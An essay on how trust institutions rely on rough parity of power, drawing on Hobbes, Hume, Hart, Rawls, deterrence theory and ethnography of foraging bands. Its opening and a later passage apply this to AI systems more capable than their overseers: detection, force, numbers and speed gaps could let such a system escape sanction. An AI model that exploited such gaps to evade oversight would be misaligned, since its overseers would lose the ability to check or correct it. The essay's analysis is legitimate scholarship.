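# Human trust institutions and their dependence on rough parity of power

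## What does it mean to say that trust rests on rough parity of power?

A trust institution is any standing practice that gives people reason to rely on others, such as courts, oversight committees, licences, contracts and gossip. Many of them work partly by threat, because a person who cheats risks being found out and punished. Political philosophers since at least Thomas Hobbes have noticed that such a threat works only to the extent that others have the power to carry it out, and have linked that power to a rough equality among human beings. This leaves open what happens to trust where the equality fails, as it does with a dictator or a secret service, and as it may with AI systems more capable than the people who oversee them.

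An ordinary purchase shows most of how institutions support trust. A customer pays a shopkeeper for a refrigerator, which he promises to deliver on Friday. Until then, she depends on a stranger. If it doesn't arrive, she can complain, and then sue. If a judge orders a refund and the shopkeeper ignores the order, a bailiff comes to seize his stock. If he bars the door, police officers come, and more follow until they get in. Disputes over refrigerators almost never get that far because everyone involved knows roughly how they would end.

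The judge in this story has no strength of her own, but the shopkeeper cannot beat the body of people who will act on her decision. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist 78* (1788) that the proposed American judiciary would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and would need the executive, which "holds the sword of the community", even to make its judgments effective.

A shopkeeper who gives a refund is rarely thinking about legal enforcement. He may be honest, or he may worry about his reputation in the town. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2017) notes that informal costs, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of standing, may far exceed the formal penalty. A small shop could easily lose more from a damaged reputation than from the refund.

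Some philosophers would deny that the customer trusts the shopkeeper if she is counting on the bailiff. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s "Trust" entry explains that many of them distinguish trust from mere reliance, since a person can betray someone who trusts him, while a faulty alarm clock can only disappoint its owner. On such views, the more she monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts him. Others hold a "risk-assessment" view, on which trusting people means judging the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their motive. This looser sense is the useful one for institutions. Margaret Levi argues in *Trustworthy Government* that citizens should not want to rely on trust when dealing with government, but on arrangements that make officials act in the public's interest.

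Three such arrangements do different jobs. Punishment is a harm or loss that an enforcer (whoever detects and sanctions wrongdoing) imposes on someone for breaking a rule. Oversight is the standing power to find out what someone is doing and to demand an account of it. It may involve no penalty, and an overseer who can only look and ask must refer the matter to someone else when she finds the answer unsatisfactory. A check is a power to block or undo another party's act, such as the power to withhold a required second signature on a company cheque. A check can work even on a person who has no fear of punishment, provided that he cannot cash the cheque without the signature.

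### Equals, and the group that can outmatch any of them

"Rough parity of power" covers two ideas, though it sounds like a claim that people are equals. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes a line in which Hobbes combines them, saying that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". Secret machination is one individual acting against another, while confederacy is a group acting against an individual. A court's power rests on confederacy.

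Equality between individuals is different from a group's ability to restrain any one member. Suppose ten villagers each have a strength of 1, so anyone who makes trouble faces nine to one. If one villager's strength rises to 4, he is much stronger than any single neighbour, but the other nine can still restrain him together until his strength passes 9. The group can therefore remain stronger than any member despite a good deal of inequality. Equality can also exist without a stronger group. If two equally strong people are alone on an island, neither has anyone to turn to if the other cheats.

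Equality between individuals matters, then, mainly because it makes the group stronger than any member. The political philosopher John Rawls built this into *Justice as Fairness* (1958), his early account of how questions of justice arise, which imagines self-interested people who are "sufficiently equal in power and ability" to guarantee that normally none can dominate the others. He deliberately left the degree of equality vague, so people count as equal enough if that guarantee holds. Likewise, the rough parity of power that matters for trust is the condition in which the others, acting together, can restrain any individual.

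This depends heavily on people acting together. If nine villagers, each with a strength of 1, all wait for somebody else to go first, each of them faces a man with a strength of 4 alone. Much of the work of courts and police forces is settling in advance who goes first.

Simpson's main concern is the danger that a group's superior power poses to each of its members. He was answering the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with her. The goodwill of the powerful does not count as control, since it can change. On Pettit's account, the state protects citizens from one another, and citizens protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it. Simpson objected that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to crush any single person. He imagined a slave with three masters, none of whom can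 interfere with him alone, though any two can. If all three are kind, the slave can do as he likes, but only until two of them change their minds. Simpson argued that everyone who lives in society is in that position, "kings, presidents and generals too".

A defender of Pettit can reply that domination is a relation between two wills, and that a crowd with no joint intention has no will that could dominate anyone. Simpson rejects this reply. Both sides accept that the group has the power to combine, and they disagree only about whether to call the situation domination. The strength that gets the customer her refund could also let a mob burn down the shop. Simpson concluded that a free society needs civic virtue as well as good institutions. If he is right, force cannot be the foundation of every trust institution, because something other than force has to keep the strongest group from misusing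 its strength.

### When a violation pays

A stronger group makes punishment possible. Whether the prospect of punishment keeps a particular shopkeeper honest depends on how the punishment compares with what he could gain by cheating. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham made it his first rule of punishment that its value must be enough to outweigh the profit of the offence. Otherwise, he thought, the offence will happen anyway and the punishment will be wasted. The economist Gary Becker (1974) put the idea into modern form in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, arguing that a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways.

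Written out, the deterrence condition is that a violation does not pay when

chance of detection × chance that the sanction is then carried out × size of the sanction > gain.

Suppose cheating brings 10 more than honest dealing, and the sanction is 40. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment after detection must exceed 10/40, or one in four. If each chance is 0.6, their product is 0.36 and the expected sanction is 14.4, which is more than the gain. If the chance of detection falls by half to 0.3, the product falls to 0.18 and the expected sanction to 7.2, so cheating becomes profitable even though the law, the penalty and the judge's determination have not changed.

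Bentham proposed that as punishment becomes less certain, it should become proportionally more severe. In the example, the sanction would have to rise from 40 to about 56. He also wanted the penalty to reflect offences that had probably gone undetected. If a man passes bad coin ten times and officers catch him once, a penalty that only just outweighs the profit of one offence leaves him well ahead on the ten.

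Either of the two chances may itself depend on several steps. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities: of apprehension, of conviction given apprehension, and so on. Each uncertain step therefore lowers the overall chance. Suppose "carried out" means that a court must first rule against the shopkeeper and an officer must then collect. If each of those steps also succeeds six times in ten, the combined chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. That is below one in four, so he is not deterred, even though each office is fairly competent.

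In the formula, halving the chance of a sanction while doubling its size leaves the result unchanged. A combined chance of 0.36 with a sanction of 40 gives 14.4, and so does a chance of 0.18 with a sanction of 80. Becker showed that offenders would be indifferent between the two only if they were neutral about risk. The rarer, heavier penalty deters people more if they dislike risk and less if they like it. The common observation that certainty deters better than severity therefore implies, on his account, that offenders on the whole like risk.

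The evidence does point that way, at least for prison. Nagin reviewed five studies that he found convincing:

- A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful reason to pay.
- California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more for a third serious conviction, went with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who already had two strikes.
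- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over found no convincing drop in offending. In one of them the young men did think that jail had become more likely.

Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught accounts for most of the deterrent effect, and that adding years to an already long sentence deters people little or not at all. He added that being caught has to lead to something unpleasant. People paid their fines because they faced jail if they didn't.

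This limits Bentham's remedy. An enforcer who is becoming less able to detect violators can raise the penalty, but past some point the extra severity adds very little deterrence. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment looks too harsh, in which case raising the penalty makes it less likely to be imposed.

The condition identifies when honesty has to come from something other than fear of the penalty, and it can do this even if some people don't calculate before they cheat. Bentham went further. He answered the objection that people don't calculate by claiming that all men do, "some with less exactness, indeed, some with more", and most of all where money is at stake. That seems too strong as psychology.

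### Four gaps

The shopkeeper is an easy case because he is weaker than the police, cannot hide a missing refrigerator from the woman who paid for it, is one of a manageable number of defaulting traders, and will still be there next month. If any one of these were not true, a different part of the deterrence condition would be weaker.

A **force gap** exists when the overseen party can physically or legally resist the sanction, as a general with loyal troops or an official with immunity can. This lowers the chance that the sanction is carried out. If that chance falls to zero, the size of the penalty no longer matters.

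An **information gap** exists when the overseen party knows what it did and the overseer does not. This makes detection less likely, so even an overwhelmingly strong enforcer may not know where to use its strength.

A **numbers gap** opens when there are more violations than the enforcer can handle, and it lowers both chances. In Becker's model, keeping the conviction rate constant costs more as offences increase, so on a fixed budget the rate has to fall. Inspectors who can penalise 60 violations cover 60% of 100 but only 20% of 300. At 20%, a sanction of 40 has an expected value of 8, which is less than a gain of 10.

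In a **speed gap**, the overseen party completes its action before the enforcer can respond. This weakens checks first, because nobody can block what has already happened. Punishment becomes less likely if the offender is out of reach by the time anyone moves against him. Delay may also make the sanction feel smaller to the offender, and Bentham wanted larger punishments to compensate. If a late penalty of 40 feels like a prompt one of 27, the expected sanction in the example falls from 14.4 to about 9.7, just under the gain. Nagin is more doubtful about the effect of delay. He writes that putting off a fine is always an advantage, but a person facing prison may quite rationally want to get it over with.

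The gaps also compound. If the chance of detection in the original example falls by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.45, the expected sanction is 10.8 and cheating is still not worthwhile. The same is true if only the other chance falls by a quarter. If both do, the expected sanction drops to 8.1 and cheating becomes worthwhile. A party that is stronger than its overseers is often better informed as well, so the two gaps probably occur together in most cases.

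### A strong thesis and a weak one

The strong thesis is that there is no trust without parity. If nobody can restrain the stronger party, the weaker has no good reason to rely on it, whatever it promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry notes that we demand justice but beg for charity, and that duties of justice are characteristically ones somebody can make us perform. David Hume concluded from the human domination of animals that people should treat them gently but are under no restraint of justice towards them. The strong thesis in its bleakest form applies the same reasoning to a tyrant and his subjects. The *Justice* entry warns, though, against making enforceability part of the definition of justice. A parent who gives presents to several children ought to be fair, but no one may rightfully force her to be.

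The weak thesis is that coercive mechanisms weaken as the gap between the parties grows, while others need not. The coercive part nearly follows from the deterrence condition, so the interesting questions are how quickly these mechanisms weaken and whether enforcers can compensate. The claim that other mechanisms need not weaken, such as a promise the stronger party would lose more by breaking than by keeping, is much less secure. Bentham accepted that sanctions other than the law's can help powerfully, but thought their force "never determinate enough to be depended upon", and told legislators to plan as if they would get no help from them.

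The two theses differ on cases in which a party that nobody could have forced kept faith with a weaker one, reliably and over a long time. Such cases would refute the strong thesis. They would support the weak one only if no force was at work in the background, which can be hard to establish. Even the shopkeeper's reputation, which seems to restrain him without police, depends partly on them, because they help his customers feel safe warning each other about him.

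## Why did Hobbes, Hume and Hart tie justice to rough equality?

The idea that nobody can count on a much stronger party to do right is very old. In 416 BC Athens and its allies sent 38 ships to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in their war with Sparta, and told the islanders to submit. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of that war, presented the negotiation as a dialogue. He was in exile at the time and wrote the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of what a Greek reader would find plausible than of what the envoys said. His Athenians refuse to discuss who is in the right. They say that right comes into question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...".

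The Melians' best answer is that power shifts. They argue that anyone in danger benefits from a custom of listening to appeals to fairness, and that Athens may need that custom itself one day, since its fall would invite terrible revenge. The envoys reply that they will take the risk. They recommend moderation towards weaker parties, but only because it tends to succeed. The Melians refused to submit and put their hope in the gods and in Spartan help, which never came. After a siege the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take over the island.

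Some decades later, in Book 2 of *The Republic*, Plato had the character Glaucon explain why people would invent justice. Glaucon doesn't believe the theory and wants Socrates to refute it. On this theory, the best position is to wrong others and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrongs with no power to retaliate. Most people can't secure the first or avoid the second, so they agree on laws against wronging one another. A man strong enough to resist such an agreement "would be mad" to enter it.

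Glaucon backs this up with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon says anyone with such a ring would behave the same way, however just he had seemed before. Gyges is no stronger than the other shepherds, but he can act unjustly because others can't see what he does, so the theory doesn't depend on force alone. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that people without a ring can get away with injustice nearly as well with the help of secret clubs and teachers of rhetoric who know how to sway a court.

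### Hobbes: equals are dangerous to each other

Thomas Hobbes turned the thought into an argument for government. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he begins by arguing that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. He thinks people are even more equal in prudence, which comes with experience. As proof he says, partly as a joke, that nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

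People with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want something that only one can have, neither has a reason to back down, and they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to combine to take it, and perhaps his life, and those who take it then face the same danger from others. The most reasonable defence is therefore to strike first and keep mastering others until nobody is left who could pose a threat. Even people who would happily live quietly have to do this, because some enjoy conquest for its own sake and will eventually overrun anyone who only defends himself. Pride also causes quarrels, over things as small as a word or a smile.

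Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man. He means a period in which everybody knows that others are ready to fight, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. Nobody farms, builds or trades then, because nobody can be sure of keeping the proceeds. Everyone therefore has reason to accept "a common power to keep them all in awe". Hobbes points out to readers who find this too gloomy that they lock their doors at night, even though they know there are laws and armed officers.

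Hobbes's argument depends on rough equality. If one person were so strong that no alliance could endanger him, he could stop fighting once he had subdued the rest, and would not need a common power. But Hobbes's remedy creates a party that strong. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on Hobbes's moral and political philosophy explains that he held the sovereign's authority must be neither divided nor limited. If subjects may judge whether the government has overstepped its limits, they will disagree and may fight. If a higher body judges instead, the same problem arises about that body.

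In *Leviathan*, subjects keep a right to resist when their lives are at stake, which led one contemporary, Bishop Bramhall, to call the book a "Rebell's Catechism". Otherwise Hobbes accepted an unrestrained ruler as necessary to restrain everyone else, because he thought almost any government was better than civil war.

### Hume: gentle usage without justice

A century later David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he meant mainly the rules about property and promises. He imagined changes in the human condition and asked whether such rules would still do any good.

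Justice applies where goods are scarce but not desperately so, and where people are partial to themselves and their friends but able to see the benefits of fair dealing. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to divide it up, and if people cared about each other as much as about themselves, nobody would need to bind a neighbour with a promise. In a famine or a shipwreck, people may seize what they need to survive. A good man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself, even with someone else's sword.

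On what Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, calls the standard account, scarcity and limited generosity make justice possible and necessary. Hume turns to rough equality a few paragraphs after discussing these conditions, as a further case. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and can never make humans feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not, strictly speaking, restrain how people treated them. The creatures would hold their possessions only by human permission, and relations with them would not count as society, which supposes "a degree of equality".

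In Hume's view, humans would owe the weak creatures kindness but not justice because kindness is a natural virtue and justice an artificial one, a distinction that Shmidt (2014), in *The "Progress of the Sentiments" in Hume's Political Philosophy*, takes from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. Each act of a natural virtue, such as generosity or mercy, does some good by itself, and anyone who sees it approves through sympathy. A single just act, such as returning a fortune to a miser, may do no good, because the benefit of justice comes from nearly everyone keeping to the rule. Justice therefore needs a scheme of cooperation, while kindness does not, and Hume thought the stronger side would gain nothing from such a scheme with creatures who cannot make trouble by leaving it.

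Hume calls justice "useless" in this case, but rules protecting the creatures' possessions would be extremely useful to the creatures and useless only to the humans. His official standard is public utility, so he needs some reason to leave the creatures out of the public, and the only one he offers is that they are too weak to belong to it. *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice* tries to answer a longstanding complaint that Hume's justice covers little besides property. If the complaint is right, exclusion from justice might be milder than it sounds, since humanity would still forbid cruelty. But Hume says that the creatures could not possess "any right or property", which leaves them with nothing to invoke if humans stop being kind.

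Hume thought that this was plainly the situation of animals. Then he turned to two groups of people. The superiority of Europeans over the peoples of the Americas, he wrote, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, so that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His wording implied that the colonisers' inference was a mistake. Their advantage was large, but it wasn't the total superiority of his example. He also condemned their cruelty, which would have been wrong even if their superiority had been total, but he didn't say that the colonised would still have had a claim to justice in that case.

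Hume wrote next that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, and that men acting together were physically strong enough to maintain this tyranny everywhere. Yet women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by charm and persuasion, and so to share in the rights of society. This is a thin history of women's rights, but it adds a way for a weaker party to gain protection without becoming stronger, which is to divide the people who would otherwise act together against it.

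### Hart: equality makes sanctions possible

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971, adopted Hume's list and called it "the circumstances of justice", the background conditions that make cooperation possible and necessary. Some concern the world: people live together in one territory, goods are moderately scarce, and, as in his 1958 essay, nobody is powerful enough to dominate the rest. Others concern the people, who have different plans of life and make competing claims. Without such circumstances, Rawls wrote, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb. He said his summary added nothing essential to Hume, and he also referred readers to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

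In "Laws and Morals," chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asks which rules any society must have if its members want to survive. His answer draws on five obvious facts about human beings: they are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, and they have limited altruism, limited resources, and limited understanding and strength of will. Approximate equality means that no one can dominate the others for long without help, because "even the strongest must sleep at times."

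Hart uses rough equality twice, first to explain why people need rules of mutual forbearance, such as rules against killing and stealing. These rules are irksome, but for people who are roughly equal the alternative is worse. If a few people were immensely stronger than the rest and needed less sleep, they would have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. This reasoning is close to Hobbes's, but without the sovereign.

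Rough equality also explains why sanctions work. Once people follow the rules, some will be tempted to break them while still enjoying their protection. Those who comply voluntarily would be foolish to continue without some guarantee that they won't lose out to the cheats. Punishment can provide that guarantee only if the people who support the rules are stronger than the people who break them. This is normally true among equals, because the benefits of forbearance are so obvious that its supporters outnumber any likely group of offenders.

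If some people were vastly more powerful than others, the wrongdoers might be the stronger side, and trying to punish them might do at least as much damage as leaving them alone. Hart thought the weak would have to submit to some strong man and live under his protection on whatever terms they could get, while rival strong men fought or kept an uneasy peace. He saw something like this in relations between states.

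For Hart, then, sanctions are not the usual reason people obey. He argued that reason demands "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system", and that coercion can only begin if enough people accept the rules without it. The number needed depends on the circumstances and can be less than everyone. A disciplined, armed master group can protect its own members and hold down another group, even a larger one, if that group cannot organise. Slave-owning societies did this, and Hart mentions Nazi Germany and South Africa as modern parallels. He thought a legal system makes the danger worse, because legislatures, courts and officials bring great gains but also let the people who control them oppress others whose support they don't need.

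### Three different claims

Hobbes, Hume and Hart all connect justice with rough equality, but they don't all make the same claim. One claim is that people invented rules of justice because none of them was strong enough to do without such rules. Another is that people can enforce the rules on one another only if the potential rule-breakers are not too strong. A third is that a person or creature is entitled to justice from others only if it is roughly their equal in power.

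Glaucon's theory is mainly about origins. Tebble makes a similar distinction between Hume, who asks how rules of justice came about and why following them counts as a virtue, and Rawls, who asks when it makes sense to call rules just. Neither Hobbes nor Hume offers much history, so the evidence on origins has to come from anthropology. Hobbes believed his war of all against all had never prevailed over the whole world, although he thought some peoples in America lived in it. Hume doubted that it had ever existed, since people grow up in families that teach them some rules.

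Hart makes the claim about enforcement. Hume's example of the weak creatures commits him to the claim about entitlement, and the Athenian view that right is in question only between equals implies the same claim.

People often confuse how justice began, who can enforce it and who is owed it, but answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A rule that began among equals can later cover people who are not equals. Hume describes justice spreading from families to societies, and then to separate societies that deal with each other. People too weak to enforce a claim can still have one. Hart describes societies that denied slaves all protection, and says this offends principles of morality and justice that every modern state at least professes. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* starts from the old Roman definition of justice as the constant will "to render to each his due",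 which doesn't mention anyone's power to obtain it.

Some writers on AI have considered cases in which humans are the weaker party. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that existing social contracts rest on the assumption that people are broadly similar in intelligence, and that much more intelligent machines would make that assumption false. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse has asked what might happen to human rights if such machines existed. The three claims have different consequences here. Such machines would not change how justice arose among humans. If Hart is right about enforcement, humans could not force a far stronger machine to honour an agreement. The machine would owe humans nothing more than gentle usage only if Hume is right about entitlement.

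### People with nothing to bargain with

The British political theorist Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), gave the name "justice as mutual advantage" to theories in which justice is an agreement that leaves every participant better off than no agreement would. Barry thought that Hume and Rawls each had two theories of justice, one of them of this kind. *Someone Else's Shoes*, a *London Review of Books* essay on Barry's argument, describes the difficulty that unequal advantage at the start produces unequal advantage at the end, because the weak have to settle for less or the strong may refuse to deal at all.

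Rawls had already given an illustration from a 1955 lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and each disturbs the other. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither played, while Luke would prefer silence. That makes Matthew's threat to play regardless more effective, so Braithwaite's "fair" division gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposed that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and that Luke plays violin sonatas. The same method would let Matthew play whenever he likes. For Rawls, "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling things by force and cunning.

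The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that theories that tie justice to rough equality give no claims to people who can neither threaten others nor offer them anything, however much they suffer. He preferred the view that people have claims because of what they are, for example beings with needs and interests. He also pointed out that whether somebody can contribute depends partly on how a society arranges its work. A person who cannot climb stairs contributes little in an office without a lift. If justice covers only contributors, nobody can ask whether it was fair to build the office that way.

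Martha Nussbaum extended the criticism to Rawls in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Rawls makes his contracting parties choose principles without knowing their own talents or social position, which rules out threats, but he still assumes that they are roughly equal in power and ability. Nussbaum argued that this treats two questions as one: who chooses the principles and whom the principles are for. People with severe mental disabilities may be unable to help choose the principles, as may animals, but in her view this does not exclude them from justice.

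David Gauthier, the best-known modern defender of the mutual-advantage approach, accepted much of this. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to show that self-interested people would rationally accept moral constraints. He thought such constraints make sense only among beings whose powers are roughly equal or complement each other. Among unequals, the stronger side may do best by coercing the weaker, and Gauthier conceded that his theory gives it no reason to stop. He placed animals and people born with severe disabilities outside such a morality.

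Gauthier did have an answer for cases where the weaker side has something to offer. He tells a story about masters who grow tired of paying for whips and guards, and free their slaves on condition that they go on serving voluntarily. Once the threat has gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep the bargain. Gauthier concludes that agreements last only if nobody bargains with what he gained by coercion. This protects slaves because the masters want their labour, but it doesn't protect someone whose labour nobody wants.

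Another reply is that anyone can become disabled, so even selfish people have reason to support protections they may need later. Many also have children or parents who depend on them. These replies cover a lot of people, but not those who are weak from birth and have no powerful friends. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has questioned the assumption that a theory of mutual advantage must reserve its benefits for contributors. He argued that a society could maintain a convention in which productive members support those who can't contribute, and anyone who refuses loses his own benefits, so that each productive member acts in his own interest by complying. Vanderschraaf still thought that the objection applied to Hume, and *Hume and Vanderschraaf* replies by defending the theory in the *Treatise* rather than the one in the *Enquiry*.

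Vanderschraaf seems right that such a convention is possible, but he doesn't show that self-interest requires it. The same productive people could settle just as stably on a convention that leaves the vulnerable out, and under a theory of mutual advantage they would have no reason to think they had wronged anyone. So Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum's objection seems to succeed against the claim about entitlement, since a theory that makes people's claims depend on their power to press them leaves out most of what people want from justice.

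The critics' objection does not refute the claim about enforcement. Barry can say that the Melians had justice on their side, and Hart can add that nobody could make the Athenians respect it. The critics' worry depends on something like Hart's point, because if the powerless could always get what others owed them, it would matter much less whether a theory recognised their claims.

Under the enforcement claim, however, a weak victim can rely on other people's strength. A baby cannot deter a violent parent, but neighbours, social workers and police officers can. The customer with the missing refrigerator relies on others in the same way, and so do the vulnerable in Vanderschraaf's convention, where the productive members hold one another to the rule. Hume's creatures are helpless because no human takes their side against other humans. Women, in his account, did better because they could win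 over some of the men. The weak can therefore have enforceable claims in a very unequal world, provided that some of the strong are willing to restrain the rest and nobody is too strong for them to restrain.

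## How do small foraging bands restrain a stronger member?

Anthropologists have rarely found a nomadic foraging band dominated by its strongest hunter, although Hobbes thought that people with no common power over them would be at war until somebody mastered the rest. A band is a group of perhaps 30 to 50 people who live by hunting and gathering and move camp several times a year. Bands are a fair test of Hobbes's view because they have no police or judge, and their leaders, if they have any, can advise people but not order them about.

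One explanation is that nomadic families must carry all their possessions, so nobody can accumulate enough wealth to give orders. In *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes objects that this can't fully explain their equality, because all the great apes have male hierarchies without accumulating wealth.

Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who had also studied wild chimpanzees, argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that people in bands want to dominate as much as anyone else does, and that humans share with other apes both this desire and a strong dislike of being dominated. Few people can count on ending up on top, so most would rather have nobody there, and they gang up on anyone who tries. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". On this view, a band stays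 equal only as long as its members keep working at it.

Richard Lee, who did fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari in the 1960s, described how they keep successful hunters humble. A hunter who has killed a large animal sits down quietly and, if asked, says he saw nothing, or maybe just a tiny animal. The people who go to fetch the meat then complain loudly about walking so far for a pile of bones. A well-known healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, and "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". Insulting the meat, the healer said, cools his heart. Whoever owns the first arrow to hit an animal shares out the meat, and because hunters often trade arrows, the owner may not have been on the hunt. People would probably not go to this trouble if successful hunters had no urge to dominate them.

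Equality in these bands is mainly among adult men. When a visiting scientist asked about chiefs among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, a man called Kankoat said they had many, since all the men were captains and all the women were sailors. Boehm found that authority within the household often goes unchecked and that many husbands dominate their wives. A band can protect household heads from each other very well while doing much less to protect the people under them.

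### From gossip to killing

Bands have a range of sanctions but usually need only the mild ones, starting with gossip. People who share a camp see a great deal of each other, and in Boehm's phrase the band keeps a dossier on everyone, so a bully has little chance of hiding what he does. Gossip also lets people learn that others feel the same way before anyone has to confront him.

The group's next step is to criticize and mock the stronger member. When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, they showed him that they found this funny. The Paliyans of India mocked men who invoked the gods to get their way, and mocked the gods as well. If a leader gives orders anyway, people can ignore them. The Arapaho of North America once lost respect for a chief but left him in his position and ignored his orders.

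Jean Briggs, an American anthropologist, experienced a stronger sanction while living with an Inuit family in northern Canada that had adopted her as a daughter. Her temper alarmed the group, whose members hardly ever showed anger. Once, when slush fell into her typewriter, she threw a knife into a pile of fish in front of guests. Later, some visiting sportsmen ruined one of the group's two canoes and asked to borrow the other, and Briggs argued heatedly with them on the group's behalf, without its agreement. After that, people remained polite and generous but almost stopped visiting her tent for months, until someone explained to them that she had been angry for their sake.

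When a band cannot expel a stronger member, the others can leave him. Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his campaigns became close to suicidal, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. Desertion is an unusual sanction because nobody has to overpower the offender, who simply loses the people he could use his strength on. The deserters need somewhere else to go, however, and in the Arctic a household that left without joining another group would probably have died.

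All of this depends on the offender needing other people's company, help or good opinion, so it does much less to restrain a man whom everyone fears. During what Boehm calls a domination episode, the problem of who goes first returns, because the first person to object may be the next to die. Killing the man is dangerous too, since his relatives may want revenge. Bands often had one of his own male relatives kill him, which left no one on his side with a reason to retaliate.

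The best-known case comes from the !Kung, now usually called the Ju|'hoansi. Lee (2003), in *Hobbes, Rousseau, and the Ju|'hoansi*, collected accounts of 22 homicides, most of them from 20 to 40 years before his fieldwork. All the killers were men, and 15 of the deaths were part of feuds. Lee thought four others could only be described as executions. In the most dramatic, the community ambushed a deranged man named /Twi, who had already killed three people, and fatally wounded him in daylight. As he lay dying, all the men shot him with poisoned arrows until he "looked like a porcupine". After he died, the women stabbed his body with spears. Lee read this as a way of sharing responsibility, and it also meant that a vengeful relative would have had to blame everybody. Boehm, describing what seems to be the same killing, adds that it was so badly organised that other people were hurt.

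The community did stop /Twi, but only after three deaths. From 1948 the Ju|'hoansi could instead take serious conflicts to a court held by a headman from the neighbouring Tswana people, and they preferred to do so. Lee thought the court was popular because it freed them from having to settle such conflicts themselves under threat of retaliation. This gives some support to Hobbes, since the Ju|'hoansi welcomed a common power even though they could manage without one.

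### How good is the evidence?

Boehm began a large survey of the ethnographic literature in 1981 and published his main results in 1993. Good descriptions of political conflict in bands are rare, so he used any source with useful information on how followers dealt with overbearing individuals, rather than drawing a sample. He read scores of accounts of foragers to get a few dozen usable reports, and guessed that he had covered about half of what existed in English or French. Among foragers, he found that followers had executed such individuals on three continents and deserted them on two.

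These tallies show that the sanctions occur in places far apart, but they are weak evidence of how common any of them is, since Boehm was looking for them. He also looked for bands that a bully had come to dominate, and found no nomadic band that one man had ruled for life or handed on to a successor. The closest case was a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly. His neighbours treated him with great "respect", and nobody had stopped him by the time the observers left. Boehm supposed that somebody eventually did, or that Greenland was an exception, but he had no evidence that anybody stopped the shaman. Most anthropologists stay for a year or two, so they could easily miss a long domination that began or ended outside their visit.

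A band can kill a bully, but the same means let a jealous man kill his rival, and executions seem to make up a small part of the killing among foragers. *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands* found that lone individuals carried out more than half of the lethal events in the 21 societies it covers. The causes included executions within the group, accidents, family disputes and rivalry over women.

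### Why weapons favour the group

The British anthropologist James Woodburn argued in 1982 that hunting weapons help keep the Hadza equal. Every Hadza man has weapons that can kill large game, so he can kill a man he fears by ambushing him or catching him asleep, at little risk to himself. Hobbes called this kind of killing "secret machination." Poison makes strength matter even less. According to Lee, the !Kung use a poison that kills a 200-kilogram antelope within a day, and a person hit by one of their arrows has about a 50% chance of surviving, even with prompt treatment. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, in *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry*, called access to such weapons a neglected approach to explaining equality.

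Weapons also make it easier for people to combine against a stronger member. In a 1999 theory of human evolution, the biologist Paul Bingham argued that humans are unusual in being able to kill one another from a distance, which lets many people attack one person at once with little danger to each of them. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm make a similar claim in *Zoon politikon* (2019), arguing that lethal weapons, together with people's dependence on each other, undermined hierarchies in which the strongest male rules, and leaders then had to persuade. Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, suggests that weapons made a planned rebellion relatively safe. These are hypotheses about a very distant past.

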